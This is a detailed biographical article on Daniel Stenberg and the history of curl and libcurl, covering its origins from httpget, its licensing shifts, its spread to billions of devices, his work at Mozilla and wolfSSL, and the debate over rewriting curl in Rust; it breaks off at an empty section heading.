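# Daniel Stenberg, founder and lead maintainer of curl

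## How curl began, 1996 to 2000

Daniel Stenberg is a Swedish programmer who leads curl, a free program for moving data to and from internet servers. People run it by typing commands. For example, `curl example.com` requests the front page from the server at that address and prints the page's text in the same window. This works because both computers follow the same protocol, an agreed set of rules for exchanging data. HTTP is the protocol for web pages, and FTP is an older one for files.

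curl is open source: anyone may read its source code, use it, change it and share it under the terms of a licence. Stenberg is its lead maintainer, which means that he reviews the changes other people send in, decides which to accept and keeps the whole thing working. Each accepted change becomes a commit, a recorded step in the history of the code with an author's name on it. The project makes two things. curl itself is a program, something a person runs. libcurl is a library, a body of code that does nothing until another programmer builds it into an application, which can then make the same transfers. Phones, cars and televisions later came to contain libcurl.

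Stenberg worked on curl mostly in the evenings until 2019, when it became his full-time job. Much of what is known about its first years comes from his own writing, and his many accounts differ in small details.

### Early career

The life story on Stenberg's website begins in Huddinge, a suburb south of Stockholm, with parents who had no interest in computers. In 1985, when he was fourteen, he and his younger brother Björn pooled their savings and bought a Commodore 64 home computer. He learned BASIC, then assembler, a language that works directly with the processor's instructions. With friends he wrote demos, short programs that show off graphics and music, and their group, Horizon, won competitions in Sweden and Denmark. His user name, bagder, dates from those years and is a misspelling of "badger" that he decided to keep.

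After military service in 1990, Stenberg applied for a university course and worked as a substitute teacher. Then a friend at IBM offered him a job. He was twenty and took it, thinking he could study later, but he never did. "I remain uneducated," he wrote in *30 years of Internet transfers with curl* (2026). At IBM he set up machines for delivery to Swedish customers. They ran Unix, a family of operating systems common on servers and workstations. The job drew him deeper into C, the language he would use to write curl. He also learned there that people gave software away. In *An Open Source journey*, he remembers a colleague proudly producing a tape full of free source code.

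At home he had moved on to an Amiga computer. He and his friend Kjell Ericson used it to write a text editor called FrexxEd, and Stenberg designed a small programming language for the editor.

In 1993 he joined Frontec Railway Systems as a full-time C developer. He wrote embedded software for trackside devices that used an infrared camera to measure the temperature of axle bearings on passing railway wagons. According to his life story, he moved to a sister business, Frontec Tekniksystem, after the summer of 1996, as a consultant placed with customers such as Ericsson. According to his 2026 post, he was still at Railway Systems that year. Either way, Frontec's Unix machines mattered to curl because he dialled into them from home to write code at night.

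### From httpget to curl

At Frontec he also discovered Internet Relay Chat (IRC), a network of chat rooms. Many had a bot, an automated participant that answered commands. In *Dancer*, Stenberg recalls that a Danish friend, Bjørn Reese, showed him the beginnings of one. The two developed it over several years and named it Dancer, from "Dane Serv", because it first served a Danish channel. It was the first open source project Stenberg contributed to regularly and his first real network program.

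People in the channels often compared prices across countries. Late in 1996, Stenberg decided that Dancer should convert currencies. *How it started*, a chapter of the project's manual, *Everything curl*, gives the sample request "please exchange 200 USD into SEK". The sums were easy, but the bot needed fresh exchange rates every day. He found a web page that listed them and looked for a small tool that could download it on a schedule.

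Stenberg found httpget, a tool by a Brazilian student named Rafael Sagula, who had released version 0.1 only days earlier, on 11 November 1996. It had almost no error checks and could not look up host names, so users had to enter the server's numeric address. Stenberg, by his own account, did not yet know how HTTP worked and learned the basics by reading Sagula's code. He fixed some bugs and made the tool accept host names. "We wouldn't wanna use IP numbers for the rest of our lifes," he wrote in the curl project's early changelog. He emailed his changes to Sagula, and version 0.2, which included them, came out on 17 December.

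Stenberg soon took over the tool. In the Software Engineering Radio interview *Daniel Stenberg on 25 years with cURL* (2022), he said that he became maintainer within weeks and guessed that Sagula had got bored with the stream of patches. In *curl*, a chapter of his online book, he writes that Sagula put out a few more releases and then asked him to take over. The two accounts are compatible, but both come from Stenberg. Sagula died in June 2016, and Stenberg regrets in *changes from before it was curl* that nobody can ask him now. The early changelog shows that Sagula was still adding features in 1997, including an option to save a download to a named file.

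Stenberg put httpget 0.1 at slightly less than 300 lines of code in the 2022 interview, but at a little over 100 in the 2026 post. He revised the figure because in February 2025 Ericson found a January 1997 email containing the source of version 0.2. Stenberg (2025), in his weekly letter *Daniel's week*, counted 110 lines of code and 30 of comments in it. Until then the oldest known copy was version 1.3. The notes to curl's *httpget* (2025), an archive of the early releases, list that version at 193 lines of code and 87 of comments, which is probably where the 300 came from. The source of 0.1 is still missing, so the figure of about 100 lines is an inference from version 0.2, though a good one.

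Stenberg then extended the tool beyond HTTP for the currency service. He found a site with many more rates, but it published them over Gopher, a menu-based system from the early 1990s, so he added that protocol. A third list of rates was on an FTP server, so he added FTP too. The name "httpget" now described only part of what the tool did, and in August 1997 he released version 2.0 as urlget, since it could fetch whatever a URL, or web address, pointed to. His accounts differ on whether Gopher or FTP prompted the new name, but the early changelog fairly strongly suggests FTP, because Gopher code was already in version 1.4, while FTP downloads and the new name both arrived in 2.0. The changelog also shows that Stenberg added the shortcut used in `curl example.com`, where the user names no protocol and the program tries HTTP, in httpget 1.5.

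According to the curl project's official history, urlget could upload files by FTP from November 1997, and soon it could send data to web servers as well. The name no longer fit a tool that also sent data, and Stenberg had noticed other programs called urlget. He wanted a short name that contained "URL" and was easy to type and pronounceable in English. He chose curl, the tool's final name, in which the c could stand for "client". It could also be read aloud as "see URL", which suited a program that prints whatever it finds at an address, though Stenberg himself says "kurl". He released curl on 20 March 1998 as version 4.0, continuing urlget's numbering.

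It had a little over 2,000 lines of code, and hardly anyone noticed it. That November, Stenberg posted a notice on the website to celebrate more than 300 downloads of the latest release. Stenberg (2020) recounts in *The journey to a curl domain* that the site was a personal page on his employer's server and that curl got its own address only in August 1999.

### The library and PHP

Until 2000, a programmer who wanted to use curl inside another application had to make that application run the curl command and read its output. In *libcurl is 24 years old*, Stenberg (2024) describes spending the summer of 2000 splitting the program into a library that did the transfers and a much thinner command-line tool that called the library. He did most of the work alone. He had not researched whether anyone wanted a library and says he went on a gut feeling.

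He also writes that he had always built curl with a library in mind. The early changelog supports this. In urlget 2.1, in 1997, he and Ericson turned the core of the tool into a function that other programs could use. In 2.7 he moved the transfer code and the command-line code into separate files. A few releases later, he redesigned the function so that he could add or remove features without changing how other programs called it.

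libcurl follows the same principle. An application prepares a transfer by setting options one at a time, all through a single function, and then starts it. When the project adds a feature, it can usually add an option and leave the function alone, so older applications keep working. Stenberg credits luck for much of how well this has lasted. Seventeen functions from the first release were still in use in 2024.

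That release, version 7.1, came out on 7 August 2000, after the longest gap between releases in curl's history. PHP, a programming language that web servers use to generate pages, added support for libcurl in version 4.0.2, dated 29 August, 22 days after the library appeared. The entry in PHP's release notes, *NEWS*, reads "Added CURL support. (Sterling)". Websites written in PHP could now use libcurl to fetch data from other servers. Stenberg has long said that PHP's many users gave the young library the testing it needed and sent in bug reports and ideas. The PHP release notes are at least consistent with heavy early use. By 11 October the PHP developers had added functions for reporting curl errors and an option for custom HTTP headers, and had fixed a bug that put stray data in the output.

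### From GPL to MPL to MIT

The library exposed a problem with curl's licence. Stenberg had first released curl under the GNU General Public License (GPL) "pretty much without thought", he writes in his life story. The GPL lets anyone use and change the code, but whoever distributes a program that includes it must release the whole program under the GPL too. A company therefore could not put such code into a product and keep the rest of the source secret.

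This was more than Stenberg wanted to demand, so in October 1998, with curl 4.9, he switched to the Mozilla Public License (MPL). Under the MPL, developers who changed curl's own code and distributed the result had to publish those changes, but they could combine curl with closed software.

The MPL worked well enough for a command-line tool, but not for libcurl, because its conditions clash with the GPL's demand that everything in the combined program be under the GPL. In *give me your view on the curl license*, an email to curl's users on 30 August, the day after PHP's release, Stenberg (2000) explained that developers could not use libcurl in a GPL program and distribute the two together. A great deal of free software was under the GPL, and more and more developers were asking him to change the licence. In November he proposed offering curl under a second licence as well, but said he worried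 that overly generous terms might put off contributors. He asked for opinions, writing, "Curl is not 'my project', I just try to steer this boat!"

From January 2001, with version 7.5.2, users could choose between the MPL and the MIT licence, and from October 2002 curl used only the MIT licence. The licence is a few sentences long, and the project has since adapted the text slightly. People may use, copy, change and sell the software for any purpose as long as they keep the copyright notice. They don't have to publish anything, and GPL programs can include curl freely.

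Stenberg accepts that a company could get rich on a modified curl and give nothing back. He thinks this rarely matters, since few companies want the trouble of maintaining a private version, and he believes the looser licence terms brought in businesses that would otherwise have stayed away. That last belief is plausible, but it is his judgement and can't be checked against a curl that stayed under the GPL.

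### Founder, and since when

Sagula wrote the first code. The earliest entry in the changelog is his: "Wrote the initial httpget, which started all this!" Stenberg has written that he "founded" the project and that he created it, which is wrong if it means he wrote the first code. He also had help building the early tool. According to the same file, Reese made it accept URLs, and Johan Andersson added support for proxies, the intermediate servers through which many offices reached the web.

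There is still a good case for calling Stenberg the founder of curl, if "curl" means the project that has carried that name since 1998 and Sagula is credited with httpget, the program it grew from. Stenberg named curl, chose its licences and made the library. He also says that by March 1998 he and the others had rewritten every line of httpget. In March 2020 he counted about 57% of curl's commits as his own. That figure may slightly overstate his share, because only he could record changes in the early years, and the tracking of authors became much more accurate after 2010.

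The age of curl depends on whether the time before it took that name is counted. The project's manual gives its birthday as 20 March 1998, and for years Stenberg counted only from then. He did not have exact dates for what came before, and an old copy of the official curl history placed the currency idea in the second half of 1997, a year late. In January 2021 Ericson sent him a forgotten copy of urlget containing the address of Sagula's web page. Stenberg looked up the page in the Internet Archive and used what he found to date the earliest releases (Stenberg, 2021, *Age is just a number or two*). He concluded that the earlier period could reasonably count, given that curl started at version 4.0. The official list of releases now opens with httpget 0.1, and Stenberg celebrated thirty years on 11 November 2026.

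## Spread across the internet and the Polhem Prize, 2001 to 2018

On 25 September 2001, Apple released Mac OS X 10.1, the first version of its operating system to include curl. In *curl's first twenty years on the mac*, Stenberg (2021) writes that this came as a complete surprise and that he no longer remembers how he found out. Apple had built its own copy from the source code of version 7.7.2, which he had released that April. Apple's previous system had included Wget, another download tool, and people generally assumed that Apple replaced it because of its licence, the GPL. Stenberg never had any contact with those who made the decision, so this is hearsay, but the timing fits because curl had been available under the MIT licence since January.

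Apple was early to include curl, but Linux distributions had it first. These are complete operating systems that volunteers and companies assemble from free software, and people had been packaging curl for them since late 1998. Debian, one such distribution, got its first curl package in May 1999, according to the curl project's history. By 2001 curl was also regularly included in the software collections of BSD, a family of free Unix systems, and the older commercial Unixes followed over the next few years. People had been able to build curl for Windows since 1997, but Microsoft began including it with Windows 10 only in March 2018.

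Stenberg had no say in how these companies maintained their copies of curl. In September 2021, Apple's current operating system included a version from March 2019 with 22 known vulnerabilities, and Windows 10 included one from August 2017. For a while, Stenberg warned Apple's security staff about new flaws before he made them public. He stopped because they complained that two weeks' notice was too short, then still took months or years to ship the fixes. He says Apple has never paid the project, sponsored it or reported a bug to it.

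Most copies of curl are copies of libcurl inside other software. After PHP adopted the library, programmers wrote bindings, the code that lets programs in other languages call it. The project knew of 26 bindings by August 2004 and 37 by November 2008. Manufacturers built libcurl into phones, televisions, cars, printers and game consoles. The licence didn't oblige them to tell Stenberg, who usually found out from a credits screen or a developer asking him for help. In about 2016 a woman emailed him because she had seen his name in the Instagram app and hoped he could fix her account. He told Software Engineering Radio that this was one of the moments when he realised how widely people used his code. In 2021 he got confirmation that the Mars helicopter mission had used curl, but nobody would tell him what for.

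### Why libcurl was easy to adopt

The MIT licence was one reason. In *xCurl*, Stenberg (2023) calls it "a license designed for maximum adoption".

For small devices, portability probably mattered at least as much. libcurl is written in C, which compiles for almost any processor. Stenberg said in the 2022 interview that there was no real alternative to C for a portable library in the 1990s, and he credits it for curl's presence on so many kinds of machine. The library also needs few or no other libraries, which helps on devices with little memory. In *the state of curl*, Stenberg (2026) listed 111 operating systems and 28 types of processor known to have run it.

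People who build libcurl can often choose which outside code it uses. HTTPS, the encrypted form of HTTP, uses a protocol called TLS, and libcurl works with several competing TLS libraries. The project added support for GnuTLS in 2005 and for the libraries built into Windows and Apple's systems in 2012. Apple first built curl with OpenSSL, later switched to its own TLS library, and then moved to LibreSSL.

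The other attraction was the stable interface, which let a manufacturer update libcurl without changing the rest of the product. Stenberg told Software Engineering Radio that the project does not break its interface, though in the early years it sometimes did. libcurl has a version number, separate from the release number, that the developers raise when older programs may stop working with the new library. They raised it to 2 in March 2001, to 3 in June 2004 and to 4 in September 2006, and the curl project's history lists no increase after that. So the interface has been stable for about twenty years, which covers nearly all of curl's spread on smartphones.

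### Five, ten and thirty billion

The project estimated 5 billion curl installations in 2018 and 10 billion in 2020. By May 2026 the number was "perhaps thirty billion", Stenberg (2026) wrote in *The pressure*. These are estimates of copies, and one person may own dozens. In 2021 Stenberg told the software podcast The Changelog that he had stopped talking about users because most copies run without anyone knowingly using them.

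Nobody can count the copies of curl directly, and downloads from its website are a poor measure because most people get curl with an operating system, a device or an app. According to the *Users of curl* chapter of *Everything curl*, the project relies on user reports, credits, licence texts and other circumstantial evidence. "We estimate and guess," the chapter says, and it puts the total at more than twenty billion.

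The 2018 figure is the easiest to examine. That September, in *The world’s biggest curl installations*, Stenberg (2018) published a list of the ten largest groups of copies he could find:

| Where the copies are | Millions | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Smartphones and tablets | 3,000 | 1.3 billion Apple devices, about 1 billion Android devices that come with curl, and 700 million more through apps |
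| Windows 10 | 500 | Windows 10 machines in May 2017 |
| Televisions | 380 | Half of the 760 million sets connected to the internet |
| Fortnite (game) | 120 | Players claimed by its maker |
| Cars | 100 | Rough estimate covering more than twenty brands |
| Macs | 100 | Apple's figure for April 2017 |
| Grand Theft Auto V (game) | 100 | Copies sold |
| Netflix devices | 90 | 70% of 130 million customers |
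| PlayStation 4 | 75 | Consoles sold |
| Internet servers | 50 | Stenberg's estimate; another source counted 75 million servers in 2013 |

The list adds up to about 4.5 billion, and is probably the source of the 5 billion figure in the project's history for October 2018. Some entries are solid, but others depend on assumptions, such as that half of all connected televisions contain curl. The Windows figure dates from almost a year before Microsoft began including curl, and Stenberg presumed that most of those machines had since updated. Phones and tablets make up two thirds of the total, so a mistake in their numbers would affect it most.

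In October 2021 he tried a different method and counted the copies of curl in his own home. In *curl installations per capita*, Stenberg (2021) put the total at between 59 and 74 for his family of four, or about 16.5 each. The household had eleven computers and six phones and tablets. It also had eight virtual machines, simulated computers that he used for development, each with its own curl. He found no sign of curl in his electric Peugeot. He reasoned that if ten copies per person were a fair average, five billion internet users would have 50 billion copies between them. A Swedish programmer's house is hardly typical, though, and he presented the exercise as a game.

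Stenberg also counted phones differently in the two estimates. In 2018 he allowed roughly one copy per phone. In 2021 he counted at least six, with one in the operating system and the rest in apps such as YouTube, Spotify and Netflix. Some of the growth from 5 billion to 30 billion may therefore come from a broader definition of an installation. His figures have also been inconsistent, since in 2017, a year before he estimated 5 billion, he wrote of "tens of billions of instances".

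Still, a total in the billions is well supported. Apple alone had about 1.3 billion active iPhones and iPads in 2018, and it includes curl's licence among the notices on those devices. Thirty billion is much less certain and could be far too high or far too low.

### Google and Microsoft imitate the interface

Two companies wanted libcurl's interface without its original code, which is in some ways better evidence of influence. In 2019 Google planned a library called libcrurl. Programs would call it just as they called libcurl, but the Chrome browser's networking code would do the transfers. According to Stenberg, nothing came of the plan.

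Microsoft offers game developers xCurl, which it describes as an implementation of the libcurl interface that meets the requirements of its game development kit. xCurl makes its transfers through WinHttp, a networking component of Windows. Developers who already use libcurl can switch by changing one line of code and linking their program to xCurl. xCurl lacks many libcurl features, including cookies and proxy support. Microsoft refers developers to libcurl's own documentation for instructions.

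Stenberg learned about xCurl in November 2023, when someone emailed him about it. Microsoft had not contacted the project. Users who examined the package found signs that it was a modified copy of libcurl 7.69, from March 2020, so Microsoft seems to have reused much of the original code. By then the curl project had recorded 40 vulnerabilities in version 7.69.1 and made 3,566 bug fixes since its release, though not all of them would affect xCurl.

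Enough programmers had written code for libcurl that two of the world's largest software companies thought it worth supporting that code on top of their own networking systems. Neither effort helps establish how many copies of curl exist.

### From consulting to Mozilla

Stenberg earned nothing from curl for most of this period. After Frontec he spent many years at Contactor. In 2009 he began working full-time for Haxx, a firm he and others had started on the side long before. He focused there on embedded Linux, the versions of Linux that run inside devices. In *curl, 17 years old today*, Stenberg writes that he kept his jobs separate from the project and that Mozilla, his fourth employer since curl began, was the first to let him spend some paid time on it.

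In November 2013, Stenberg flew to the California offices of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser, and had about seven interviews in one day, as he recalls in *Firefox*. The interviewers knew his work on curl and mostly wanted to find out whether he would fit into a team. In December he announced that he would start the following month. His post *This is my first day at Mozilla* (Stenberg, 2014), dated 13 January 2014, gives his title as Senior Network Engineer. A post a year later gives the same start date, though some biographies say that he joined in 2013.

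He worked from home near Stockholm on Firefox's networking code, which handles web requests, cookies and the lookup of server addresses. He knew the subject well but was new to work on this scale. Firefox had hundreds of developers and received more than a thousand bug reports a day. The code was in C++, a language he disliked. When he started, he told friends and readers that he would have "one foot in Firefox and one in curl", and the job did let him apply what he learned on one to the other.

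### HTTP/2 and the IETF

Working at Mozilla also gave Stenberg more time for internet standards. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes these standards, and its working groups discuss each draft in the open. By 2018 Stenberg had taken part in HTTPbis, the working group responsible for HTTP, for more than ten years. He did most of that before Mozilla employed him or in his spare time, but at Mozilla it became part of his job. Stenberg (2015) writes in *My first year at Mozilla* that he went to an IETF meeting in London and two meetings on the design of HTTP/2 that year.

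HTTP/2 was a major revision of HTTP. Earlier versions send requests as lines of text, and a browser usually has to open several connections to fetch many files at once. HTTP/2 uses a binary format and can mix many transfers on a single connection, which is called multiplexing. Requests keep the same meaning, so an application can often move to HTTP/2 without much rewriting.

curl gained the new version in stages. According to the curl project's history, the work began in September 2013, before the standard was finished, with the help of nghttp2, a separate library that handles the new format. The first real release with HTTP/2 came in March 2014. Multiplexing followed in June 2015, and in August the developers added server push, which lets a server send files before the client asks for them. From January 2016 the command-line tool tried HTTP/2 by default for HTTPS addresses. libcurl did so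 only from October 2018, a cautious delay for a library inside so many products.

Stenberg says only that he participated in making HTTP/2, and he was not its designer. He was probably useful to the standard because he had a widely used program in which to try it. He told The Changelog that he likes curl to keep up with new protocols so that he can experiment with them and server developers can use curl to test their work.

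### The Polhem Prize

On 24 September 2017, Stenberg heard that he had won the Polhem Prize, a Swedish engineering award named after the inventor Christopher Polhem. In *I’m awarded the Swedish Polhem Prize 2017*, Stenberg (2017) describes it as the country's oldest and most prestigious award for technological innovation, dating back to 1878. Sveriges Ingenjörer, the Swedish engineers' association, awards it for advanced technical inventions and for especially clever answers to engineering problems. The 2017 prize included 250,000 Swedish kronor, about 31,000 US dollars, and a gold medal.

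Stenberg was astonished to win the Polhem Prize. "How did they even find me or figure out what I've done?" he wrote, adding that he was not used to awards. The rules require an innovation to be available and competitive on the open market, which suggests a product with a price. The previous winner had worked on car seat belts. Stenberg had never sold curl, and he was pleased that the committee had been open-minded enough to recognise an open source project.

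The jury gave its reasons at the ceremony on 19 October at the Technical Museum in Stockholm, and Stenberg published an English translation in *My night at the museum* (2017). The jury praised curl as "solid engineering work" and as an example of dedicated leadership. It wrote that up to billions of people benefited from curl every day and that nearly 1,400 individuals had contributed, though the project's own count that September was 1,609. The jury also stressed that Stenberg's evening and weekend work on curl had been unpaid and "completely voluntary". That was true for most of curl's history, but Mozilla had been paying for some of his work on it since 2014.

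Stenberg sat across the dinner table from King Carl XVI Gustaf, who later handed him the Polhem Prize medal. He had bought a new suit, his first in almost twenty years. In his announcement he compared himself to the captain of a boat with a large and changing crew, and he wrote to curl's developers that he could not have done it alone. He planned to spend the prize money on a family trip to New Zealand and, if any was left, on cakes for curl's twentieth birthday. In 2023 he joined the prize's council.

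### Leaving Mozilla

Stenberg resigned from Mozilla in late 2018 without another job to go to. In *im leaving mozilla*, Stenberg (2018) called his time there "five great years" and gave 11 December as his last day, but in 2021 he told The Changelog that he had mostly been bored and felt he was no longer developing. When he left, curl also lost one of its main sponsors, since Mozilla's support had consisted of letting him spend working hours on the project.

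By then he could not travel to the United States, although he had flown there for his interviews and had met his team in Portland during his first year. He had applied for a visa around April 2018 and had been waiting for more than 214 days when he announced his resignation in November. He wrote that the visa problem was not why he was leaving, but it kept him from attending meetings his American employer held in the United States. In February 2019 he joined wolfSSL, which was also mostly American. Stenberg (2019) explained in *I’m on team wolfSSL* that he and his new colleagues would have to meet in other countries.

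## Full-time work on curl at wolfSSL, from 2019

In *Working open source*, Stenberg writes that he left Mozilla partly to try working on curl "for real" and partly for reasons he prefers to keep to himself. News of his departure brought him more than twenty job offers. He wanted to keep writing open source network libraries in C, work from home, keep his salary and, if possible, spend more of the day on curl. One offer, from wolfSSL, met nearly all of these wishes. The company, based in Edmonds, Washington, makes encryption software, including a TLS library that curl can use.

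wolfSSL publishes its libraries as open source and sells support for them. Stenberg had known its chief executive since the early 2010s and had often heard from him that curl might earn money the same way. Stenberg had never seen how to turn curl into a job without risking the project or his own finances, and here was a company already living on the model.

Stenberg started at wolfSSL on 5 February 2019 according to his announcement, though he has since given the date as 2 February. His US visa arrived in November 2020, 937 days after his embassy interview. wolfSSL had supplied an invitation letter, but the pandemic was keeping him at home by the time the visa arrived.

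### Who pays for curl

Companies sign support contracts with wolfSSL, which pays Stenberg's salary. Customers get help with curl problems, around the clock if they pay for it, and can commission new features or a version for another operating system. BlackBerry, for example, has an agreement with wolfSSL under which the curl website offers ready-made packages for BlackBerry's QNX system. In *commercial curl support!* (2019), Stenberg wrote that nobody had sold such services before and that customers couldn't buy better curl expertise.

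Stenberg handles customers' problems first, and customers influence what he works on next. Most of the benefit still goes to people who pay nothing, because the fixes go into the ordinary curl and the contracts also cover time for general improvements. He estimated that he had spent about 15,000 unpaid hours on curl before 2019. In his first year at wolfSSL he made more commits than in any year since 2005. He also kept working in the evenings, which often brought his week to 50 or 55 hours.

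The contracts are hard to sell. In *Food on the table while giving away code* (2021), Stenberg explains that thousands of companies use curl because it is free and works, and that most customers bought support only after they hit a problem they couldn't solve. He admits that this gives him a strange "incentive to not fix some problems too fast". There is little sign that he has acted on it, as the February 2019 release of curl contained 76 bug fixes and the September 2026 release contained more than 300.

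He had worried about such conflicts from the start. In 2019 he wrote that the new job "blurs the lines between my job and my spare time", and he expected questions about where the boundaries were. He trusted his friends, curl's users and his critics on Twitter to keep him honest. He also promised curl's mailing list that the project would stay "free and independent of commercial interests", which Richard Gray (2019) quoted in a reply congratulating him.

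No company or foundation owns curl, and its licence has not changed. Stenberg also keeps the project's money separate from his own. As of 2021, donations to the project went mainly to its bug bounty, while he kept donations made to him through GitHub, the site where the developers share their code. That year the project added rustls, a competitor to wolfSSL's main product, as the fourteenth TLS library that curl could use, which is decent evidence of technical independence. But the project's lead developer depends financially on one company, whose customers get priority on his time.

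Stenberg's broader complaint is that most businesses pay nothing for software they rely on. He set it out in *Enforcing the pyramid of Open Source*, written after a severe flaw in log4j, a free component inside a great many programs, alarmed the software industry in December 2021. He draws software as a pyramid, with commercial products near the top making most of the money and free components at the bottom supporting everything else. He argues that a company has little reason to pay for the bottom layer as long as it is "good enough" and the money would also help competitors.

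Stenberg wanted companies to buy support or, for small volunteer projects, to lend engineers. He warned that lending engineers could cause friction if they were paid and the people running the project were not. He was also promoting his own product, but his account of the incentives is convincing, and curl's licence lets companies use the software without doing either.

### Rock-solid curl

In November 2024 wolfSSL began offering Rock-solid curl, a series of old curl releases that Stenberg keeps repairing and that only paying customers could download. He adds security fixes and important stability fixes, but no new features. Each old release and its repaired successors form a branch. wolfSSL promised to support each branch for at least five years and to start a new one roughly every 18 to 24 months. The first version, 8.9.2, was curl 8.9.1, released that July, with two security fixes and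 a few other patches, according to wolfSSL's press release (2024).

The product is for manufacturers whose devices stay in use for many years. They need the security fixes, but an ordinary curl release also adds features and changes behaviour, so they have to retest their own product each time, as Ishikiriyama (2026) explains in *Live Webinar*, a wolfSSL announcement. Stenberg's work is mostly backporting, which means adapting a fix for today's code to work in code from a year or more ago. The licence is the same as for ordinary curl unless a customer wants a commercial one. Everyone else can get the same security fixes free by installing the newest release.

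The three branches he maintained in October 2026 began with versions 8.14, 8.16 and 8.20. Version 8.9 was not among them, although the original promise would have given it support until 2029, so the plan has evidently changed. He applied more than a hundred patches across the branches for September's updates, 55 for October's and 43 for December's. The large number of security reports is his heaviest burden, but it also modestly helps his employer's sales. In his letter of 9 October 2026, Stenberg wrote that he had noticed "slightly more interest" from possible customers as the number of known vulnerabilities grew.

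### What the lead maintainer does

Stenberg gets up before seven, has breakfast with his family and climbs thirteen steps to his office. He reads email about curl whenever he is awake. He deals with decisions first, because other developers may need his opinion before they can continue. Then he checks new problem reports for anything urgent. Serious bugs and vulnerabilities take priority even over customers. After that he works on whatever seems fun or useful, and he usually has 20 to 30 unfinished changes to choose from.

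Stenberg now spends more of his time reviewing pull requests, the code changes that outsiders propose on GitHub, and merging the accepted ones into curl. In a letter dated 21 November 2026, he reported that the project had merged code from over 200 people so far that year, a record. Many of them used AI tools, which he thinks gave them the help and confidence to take part. The maintainers also run AI programs to look for mistakes, but they still approve every change themselves.

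A new version of curl normally comes out every eight weeks, on a Wednesday. The developers accept no new features for a while after each release, so they can quickly issue a corrected version if something has broken. They then accept new features again, and publish trial versions for testing before the next release. They can shorten the cycle, as they did for version 8.23.0, which came out on 14 October 2026 after only six weeks. The next version, 8.24.0, was due eight weeks later, on 9 December.

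Stenberg also presents each release in a live video. He gave 28 talks in 2019 and 23 in 2026. In 2021 he wrote that his speaking fees were little more than pocket money and that he gave talks because it was "fun and educational".

### Not a one-man show

Stenberg (2026), in *The 2026 curl team*, objects that he gets too much credit for curl, which people often describe as a one-man show. By October, when he wrote the post, Daniel Gustafsson had left the core team, which assesses security reports and makes project decisions. Six members remained, including Stenberg. Max Dymond works on fuzzing, which feeds a program huge amounts of malformed data to make it fail. Stefan Eissing specialises in HTTP. Dan Fandrich, who made his first recorded commit 22 years before the post, looks after much of the testing. James Fuller handles security and the catalogue numbers for vulnerabilities. Viktor Szakats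 runs the systems that build curl and has made more commits than anyone except Stenberg.

Membership is by invitation and unpaid, and some people decline. Stenberg's salary from wolfSSL is therefore an unusual advantage.

In total, 1,545 people had written at least one commit. The count grew slowly at first, partly because the early records of authors were incomplete. It reached 250 in May 2014 and 1,000 in January 2022, according to *1,000 commit authors* (2022). The first thousand averaged 28 commits each, but more than 60% of them had made only one. Even in 2026, a record-breaking year, only fourteen people had made ten or more commits by late November.

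Stenberg's share of curl's commits has fallen. In February 2019 he put it at "almost 60%" of all commits, and he made 57% of that year's. In July 2026 he wrote in *1,500 curl authors* (2026), "I don't even do half of the commits anymore". He gave no exact figure, but one can be estimated from his other numbers. The whole project made about three and a half commits a day in 2019 and about eleven a day by November 2026. Stenberg (2024) noted in *18K commits* that his most recent thousand had taken him 422 days, or about 2.4 a day. If he has kept roughly that pace, he now makes about a fifth of the commits. His output has probably held up while other contributors' output has grown.

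Eissing made his first commit only about five years ago, but he is now credited with more lines of curl's production code than anyone else, including Stenberg. This count comes from `git blame`, which lists who last changed each line. Because it also credits people who reorganise old code, it doesn't prove that Eissing designed more of curl. Still, curl is not a one-man project if a relative newcomer can replace that much of the founder's code. That description fits Stenberg's public role better than the programming, since he still leads the project, speaks for it and publishes its releases.

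### The argument over Rust

Stenberg has faced years of questions and jokes about the decision to write curl in C. The language lets a program read or write outside the memory set aside for a piece of data, and attackers can sometimes use such a mistake to crash the program or take control of it. Rust, a newer language, prevents most of these errors, and critics have long urged the project to rewrite curl in it.

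In 2020, Stenberg ruled out rewriting curl in another language. Programs all over the world depended on libcurl's exact behaviour, and reproducing it would be "a massive and daunting task", he wrote. But libcurl could already use outside libraries for some of its functions, and one of those could be written in Rust without requiring changes to the applications that used libcurl.

The project tried this with hyper, a Rust library for HTTP. The Internet Security Research Group, which runs the free certificate service Let's Encrypt, paid for the work with money from Google. Stenberg worked with Sean McArthur, hyper's lead developer, who had to create a way for C programs to call hyper. They also found that Rust usually stopped the whole program when memory ran out, which is unacceptable in a library that runs inside other people's software.

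In early 2021, curl 7.75.0 was the first release that people could build with hyper. The project labelled it experimental because some tests did not work and unusual cases could crash it. The group then paid for more work, and nearly all of curl's tests eventually passed.

On 21 December 2024 the developers removed hyper from curl. "There simply were no users asking for it," Stenberg wrote in *dropping hyper* (2024). Finishing the last few percent required someone who knew C, Rust and HTTP well, and almost nobody with those skills was interested. The extra code also made every other change to curl's HTTP code harder. Stenberg called the experiment a failure but thought it had made curl stricter about malformed HTTP. Curl kept experimental support for two other Rust libraries, rustls for TLS and quiche for HTTP/3.

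Stenberg's reason for dropping hyper is sound for a small team, but the lack of demand is weak evidence of whether safer code would have helped. Few people choose the components of their copy of curl. He had pointed out in 2020 that adoption would depend on the companies and volunteers who package curl. They had little reason to choose a version marked experimental.

In autumn 2026 other programmers used AI to rewrite curl in Rust, a task he had called daunting. Stenberg (2026) discusses two Rust versions of curl and libcurl in *Actual curl rewrites in rust*. The makers of the second said it had cost 8,600 dollars. By his count, their AI agents had turned 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust in little more than three weeks. He was amused and puzzled that anyone had paid for it.

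"Writing code *once* was never the big deal," he wrote, which is in some tension with his 2020 warning. He argued that curl's thorough documentation and thousands of tests had made the work easy for the AI systems, and that keeping a copy up to date would be harder. While the agents were working, the real project had merged over 300 commits, including some 200 bug fixes that the copies lacked. But he conceded that the copies' makers could convert new commits as they appeared, at about eleven a day. The agents did the first conversion so quickly that keeping up may not be much of an obstacle. Earning the trust that libcurl has gained over twenty years of stability would take much longer.

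Stenberg judged that a language like Rust would most likely have prevented 14 (17.3%) of the 81 vulnerabilities that the project had confirmed in 2026. A reader named Jesse commented that 17.3% sounded like a very good reason for a rewrite, and that C's risks might also have discouraged developers from building some features. Stenberg disagreed, replying that good design, tests and tools made developers fearless, and that curl, if anything, had too many features.

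The 17.3% depends on Stenberg's own classification and counts every flaw equally, although memory errors are often the dangerous ones. In February 2019 he described one flaw as perhaps curl's worst in a long time. It let a server write past the end of a buffer. A memory error he fixed in October 2026 could, in a very unlikely series of events, let an attacker run code on someone's computer. A finished and well-maintained Rust version would probably remove more of the danger than his percentage suggests. He is right that a rewrite would leave most of the flaws, and it could also add new ones.

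### The blog, letters and books

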